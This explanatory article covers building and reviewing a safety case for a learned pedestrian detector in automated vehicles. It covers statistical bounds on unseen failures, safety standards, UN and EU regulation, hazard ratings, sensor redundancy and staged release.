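Suppose a manufacturer wants to release a camera-based pedestrian detector for city streets in daylight at up to 50 km/h. It defines a *dangerous miss* as a failure to report a pedestrian in the car's path for more than one second. From the acceptance criterion for the whole vehicle, it has derived a target of one dangerous miss in 100,000 hours, or 10⁻⁵ per hour. With these invented numbers, the safety case might look like this:

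| Claim | Evidence | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| Overall: at most 10⁻⁵ dangerous misses per hour | Claims 1 to 3 | The limits in claims 1 and 2 add up to 10⁻⁵, and claim 3 deals with changes after release |
| 1. Listed conditions cause at most 10⁻⁶ per hour | A reviewed list, the frequency of each condition and tests on independent recordings | Multiply each condition's frequency by the rate of misses in it, then add the results |
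| 2. Everything else causes at most 9 × 10⁻⁶ per hour | 333,000 hours of test drives without a dangerous miss from an unlisted cause; searches in simulation that found no new cause | By the zero-failure bound, the rate is at most 3 ÷ 333,000 ≈ 9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 3. In operation, the manufacturer notices if either rate rises and limits the harm | Tests of the runtime monitor, field reports and a rehearsed procedure for restricting the ODD | The car slows down when its view degrades, and the manufacturer can restrict the service while it investigates |

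About 300,000 hours without any dangerous miss would support the overall target directly. Claim 1 is still useful because the manufacturer can recalculate it for a city with more rain. But splitting the argument into separate claims can raise the chance of passing a detector that exceeds a limit. If that chance is 5% for each of claims 1 and 2, the chance of making the mistake on at least one of them can be as high as 10%.

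### From "no failure found" to "few failures remain"

The critical step is in claim 2, where the manufacturer has found no dangerous miss from an unlisted cause and concludes that few remain. The zero-failure bound justifies this conclusion only if the test drives are independent, resemble customers' driving and use the software that customers will get. Someone must also notice a dangerous miss when it happens.

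At the invented frequency used earlier, the 333,000 hours would include about 20 minutes with both confetti and a pedestrian in the car's path, enough to reveal a detector that regularly missed people in confetti. But test drivers who work Monday to Friday and avoid closed streets may never encounter a street festival, in which case their record would provide no evidence about confetti, however many hours they drove.

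Overlooked misses weaken the claim in a way that engineers can calculate. If they notice only a share q of the dangerous misses, the bound becomes

rate ≤ 3 ÷ (q × hours)

When q is one half, the same drives support a limit of 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, twice what claim 2 allows. The team can estimate q by having people carefully label a random sample of the recordings, then counting how many of the misses found this way were already known.

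A search in simulation needs a different justification, because the program chooses scenarios for their difficulty and not for how often they occur. What matters is whether the search would have found a serious weakness if the detector had one. Suppose a reviewer initially sees a 30% chance of such a weakness, and the search would find it with probability s. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the weakness exists is

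0.3 × (1 − s) ÷ [0.3 × (1 − s) + 0.7]

This chance is about 2% if s is 0.95 and 18% if s is 0.5. If the simulator cannot reveal the weakness, s is zero and the chance stays at 30%, even after a million simulated scenarios.

A team can estimate s by *error seeding*, a technique from software testing. A colleague secretly prepares 20 versions of the detector, each with a weakness in one condition, and the searchers try to find the weaknesses. If they find 15, s is about 75% for weaknesses of this kind. It is probably lower for the detector's real unknown weaknesses, since the colleague can plant only weaknesses he or she has thought of.

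In *Safe AI*, Rueß and Burton (2022) trace the difficulty to certification's assumption that engineers have a correct and complete specification before the system operates. Engineers don't have one for an open road, and Rueß and Burton conclude that we lack confidence that a safety case reflects how safe the system is. They suggest reducing uncertainty as far as is reasonably possible. For claim 2, this could be as simple as sending the test drivers out at weekends.

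### What the standards require

ISO 21448 addresses claim 2 directly, since it requires the manufacturer to show with sufficient confidence that the risk from unknown hazardous scenarios meets the acceptance criterion. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, name four principles for choosing that criterion:

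- GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", compares the new system with the existing one.
- Positive risk balance requires the safety benefits to outweigh the new risks.
- ALARP requires a risk as low as is reasonably practicable.
- MEM ties the permitted risk to the lowest natural death rate in the population.

The manufacturer then divides the criterion into validation targets for classes of scenarios. An unlisted condition has no class of its own, so the manufacturer also needs a target for driving as a whole, like the one in claim 2.

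ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles and supplements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, developers begin with the safety argument and derive requirements for the AI system partly from a definition of its *input space*, the range of inputs it may receive. They must be able to trace each safety requirement to a requirement for the data, and the reverse. Developers would then discover if a requirement about confetti had no recordings behind it, but only if somebody had written that requirement. They also monitor the system after release and must get new approval for a modified version before it returns to operation.

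A detector may meet a requirement in only part of its input space, for example in daylight but not at dusk. The AI team then has to report the limit to the engineers responsible for the vehicle, who can exclude dusk from the ODD or add a safeguard. If the team reported only an average over daylight and dusk, the engineers would not see the problem.

UL 4600 is an American standard for evaluating autonomous products. According to *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026), it requires rigorous justification of safety claims and explicitly names problems with neural networks, including their vulnerability to attacks. The developer of the pedestrian detector would therefore have to defend the step in claim 2, not just report the 333,000 hours.

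### The binding rules

These standards are voluntary, but a manufacturer must obey the law wherever it sells its cars. On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated vehicles (*First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, The Straits Times, 2026). The rules consist of two texts. UN Regulation No. 185 sets requirements for approving vehicles, including cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheelers, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulations. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a model that each country can turn into national law.

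The Straits Times gives the rules' starting date as January 2027, while WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gives it as about a month after adoption. January is more plausible for Regulation No. 185, because countries normally have six months to object to a new UN regulation. WAM also reports that an automated vehicle must drive at least as well as a competent human driver, and that its manufacturer must show that it poses no unreasonable risk and keep monitoring its performance.

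In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley describes the safety case as the centre of the January draft of the technical regulation. The manufacturer must show that any residual risk is below the level of unreasonable risk, but the draft sets no numerical limits on performance. Sidley mentions no separate duty to provide evidence about unknown scenarios, but a manufacturer can hardly justify its residual risk without discussing them, so the draft requires such evidence at least indirectly.

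How much evidence an authority will expect depends partly on guidance that was still a draft in mid-2026. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a proposal by the European Commission to judge test coverage by the operating environment, the vehicle's driving skills, the types of scenario and the traffic rules, with a footnote that no single item is enough. All four measure how much of a described set the tests cover, so even complete coverage on all four would not settle claim 2. A more promising proposal would let assessors run their own tests inside, at the edge of or outside the ODD, where they could show the camera something missing from the manufacturer's list.

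The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), last consolidated in March 2026, sets the EU's own rules for approving fully automated vehicles. Authorities test and approve a vehicle type before anyone may sell it. A developer may offer this approval as evidence about unlisted conditions. Since approval alone does not show that anyone looked for such conditions, a reviewer should then ask which paragraph of the regulation and which tests dealt with them.

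As of Sidley's analysis in March 2026, the United States had no federal regulation specifically for automated driving, so manufacturers had no federal duty to provide evidence about unknown scenarios before release. They certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, which by law must be specific and objective. The UN text does not change this automatically, and Sidley considers the United States almost certain not to copy it into national law. NHTSA (2026) did ask for public comments on the draft, partly to inform possible action at home. In October it submitted a paper to the UN working group that lists a safety case among possible chapters, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Until such plans become rules, NHTSA will deal with unlisted conditions mainly through investigations and recalls, after those conditions have caused trouble.

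### Ratings that need an unknown frequency

Before building a safety case, engineers usually rate each hazard to decide how much effort it needs. ISO 26262 rates hazards caused by faults on severity (S), the driver's ability to control them (C) and exposure (E), which is how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous. Together, these ratings determine a safety integrity level from A to D, with D the most demanding. Lower risks are labelled QM, for "quality management", and need only ordinary quality control.

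Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm argue that many teams wrongly skip the SOTIF analysis for AI components with a QM rating. In their example, a car offers hands-free driving on motorways, but its perception software mistakes a similar road next to a motorway for the motorway itself and offers hands-free driving there. The driver accepts, and without any part failing, the car leaves its lane and hits something. The hazard is rated QM because its severity, exposure and controllability are each 2. Under ISO 21448, however, the possible injury and the difficulty of avoiding it are enough to require an assessment of residual risk.

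The argument is sound, although the example doesn't show how large the risk is, because Abbaspour and colleagues assume that it exceeds the acceptance criterion. Their illustrative requirements also need a better link to harm. These are at least 99% correct classifications and no more than one false classification in ten hours. At five results per second, a 1% error rate would allow 1,800 errors in that time. Even one error in ten hours at 100 km/h is 10⁻³ errors per km, whereas their example target for the system is 10⁻⁶ undesired events per km. The safety case would therefore have to show that no more than one error in 1,000 leads to an undesired event.

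The rating in this example also depends heavily on the exposure class, as the standard table that they reproduce shows:

| Exposure | Severe injury, normally controllable (S2, C2) | Possibly fatal, hard to control (S3, C3) |
|---|---|---|
| E1: very low | QM | A |
| E2: low | QM | B |
| E3: medium | A | C |
| E4: high | B | D |

For a broken camera, the relevant exposure might be the time a car spends near pedestrians, which engineers can get from traffic data. With confetti, the disturbance is part of the dangerous situation, so the rating depends on how often it occurs. If nobody knows that frequency, a missed pedestrian in a driverless car could receive any level from A to D. Engineers who have never seen a condition may well assume that it is rare and choose the lowest level.

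Pavlitska and colleagues apply the ISO 26262 rating to five weaknesses of neural networks, including poor generalisation and poor robustness. They combine it with a cybersecurity rating based on an attack's impact and feasibility. They rate an attack that places an unfamiliar object in front of a car as high impact, medium feasibility and high overall risk. Combining the ratings is useful because the same weakness can matter with or without an attacker. But they acknowledge that the ratings are subjective and come from their own judgement, not from incident data or a panel of experts.

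One of their hazards is a failure to detect objects in unseen conditions. They base its exposure rating on how often adverse driving conditions occur, which a team could look up in weather records. Those records don't measure how often conditions missing from the training data occur, and such conditions may occur in perfect weather. A rating based on weather records would look well supported but describe a different hazard.

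Assuming the highest exposure for everything avoids this mistake, but then every possibly fatal hazard that is hard to control gets a D, and the rating no longer helps the team set priorities. A better approach is to rate the hazard for each plausible exposure class and see whether the decision changes. If it does, the frequency is worth measuring. A team that would add a second sensor at level B as well as at level D, for example, doesn't need to know the frequency.

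The same problem arises after release. SAE International, an engineering association, proposed UN guidance under which a performance problem counts as an unreasonable risk only if an analysis of its frequency and severity supports that conclusion. After one or two incidents, the frequency would still be uncertain, and a manufacturer could use that as a reason to wait. The safety case should therefore specify in advance how many incidents will lead to a restriction.

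### What to do when the evidence is missing

Some engineers would restrict the ODD until the evidence exists. HORIBA MIRA's *AV Safety and Security Abridged Report* (2023) describes modes for bad weather in which the vehicle drives more slowly, omits certain manoeuvres or avoids parts of the route. It also requires the ODD to include every foreseeable situation that the system would have to detect and respond to immediately. A manufacturer therefore can't deal with confetti just by excluding it from the ODD, because the car may be in a cloud of it before anyone can keep it away. A lower speed limit is more useful because it also reduces the harm from disturbances that nobody has identified.

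Others rely on sensors of different kinds. Suppose a camera and a LiDAR each miss one pedestrian in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both miss the same pedestrian only once in

1,000 × 1,000 = 1 million encounters

Showing that one sensor misses fewer than one in 1,000 encounters takes about 3,000 independent encounters without a miss. Showing directly that two sensors both miss in fewer than one in a million takes about 3 million. Testing each sensor separately and multiplying the miss rates therefore avoids nearly all the testing, but it assumes that the sensors fail independently. If something such as dense spray blinds both in one encounter in 10,000, they fail together about 100 times as often as the multiplication suggests.

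A reviewer can check for this without 3 million encounters by calculating the share of the camera's missed pedestrians that the LiDAR also missed. That share would be 0.1% if the sensors were independent, but about 10% with the shared cause. Among 50 pedestrians missed by the camera, the LiDAR would probably miss none in the first case and about five in the second. People have to label the recordings for this check, because neither sensor can reveal a pedestrian whom both missed. An amendment to the UN technical regulation proposed in June 2026 would have manufacturers describe how redundancy and diversity help in failure situations, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), but describing two different sensors does not show that they fail independently, especially in untested conditions.

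A manufacturer can also release the system in stages. If n hours have passed without a dangerous miss and the next stage lasts m hours, the expected number of dangerous misses in that stage, at the limit given by the zero-failure bound, is

3 × m ÷ n

A stage as long as all the driving before it could therefore bring three dangerous misses on average, and one ten times as long could bring 30. Small steps limit the harm, but the people on the street are still part of a test they haven't agreed to. The stages also have to add new conditions, because putting ten times as many cars into the same suburb adds many hours of driving but few unusual events such as festivals.

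The strictest position is to refuse to certify learned perception for such uses. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), written by a group from the aviation, rail and car industries, does not go that far, but it describes several challenges that could keep machine learning out of certified systems. Two of these, specifying the task and showing that the data are representative, bear on claim 2. A supporter of refusal can argue that an authority should not approve a detector when its developer has no sound estimate of how often it will miss people.

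Rueß and Burton separate the difficulty of the task from the difficulties of machine learning. Their analysis suggests that banning learned perception would leave the unlisted conditions in place, because nobody can fully specify an open road for a hand-written detector either. A ban may also prevent a safer service from replacing human drivers, although the crash records that would show this are disputed.

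The case for refusal is strongest when a driverless car depends on a single detector at a speed that leaves no time to recover. It is much weaker for an emergency brake in a car with a human driver, who can still brake if the detector misses a pedestrian, though needless braking would still need its own limit. Between these extremes, three measures work well together: a low speed, a second sensor for which the team has counted how often both sensors miss the same object, and small stages with a fixed stopping rule. None of them requires a complete list of the noise the detector could face.

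### Questions for the developer

NCC Group's *Goal Based Regulation*, from a security consultancy, warns that companies can pick favourable data to support a broad claim such as "safer than a human driver" unless they have to break it down into arguments and evidence. For a pedestrian detector, a reviewer could begin with these questions:

| Question | Answer that should cause concern |
|---|---|
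| Which conditions did you remove from the list, and why? | "Only the irrelevant ones", without a record of who decided |
| What kinds of failure could your search not have found? | "We ran a million scenarios and found nothing" |
| How many independent drives support the result, and on which days, in which places and in what weather did you record them? | "We tested two million frames" |
| How do you know that you noticed the dangerous misses? | "The detector reported no problems" |
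| Where does the frequency behind each risk rating come from? | "Our experts agreed that it is very rare", without a range or a source |
| Of the pedestrians whom one sensor missed, how many did the other miss too? | "The sensors use different physics, so we multiplied the miss rates" |
| Which of your evidence still applies after the latest software update? | "All of it, because the change was small" |
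| What result would make you restrict or stop the release, and who can order it? | "We would decide that when it happens" |
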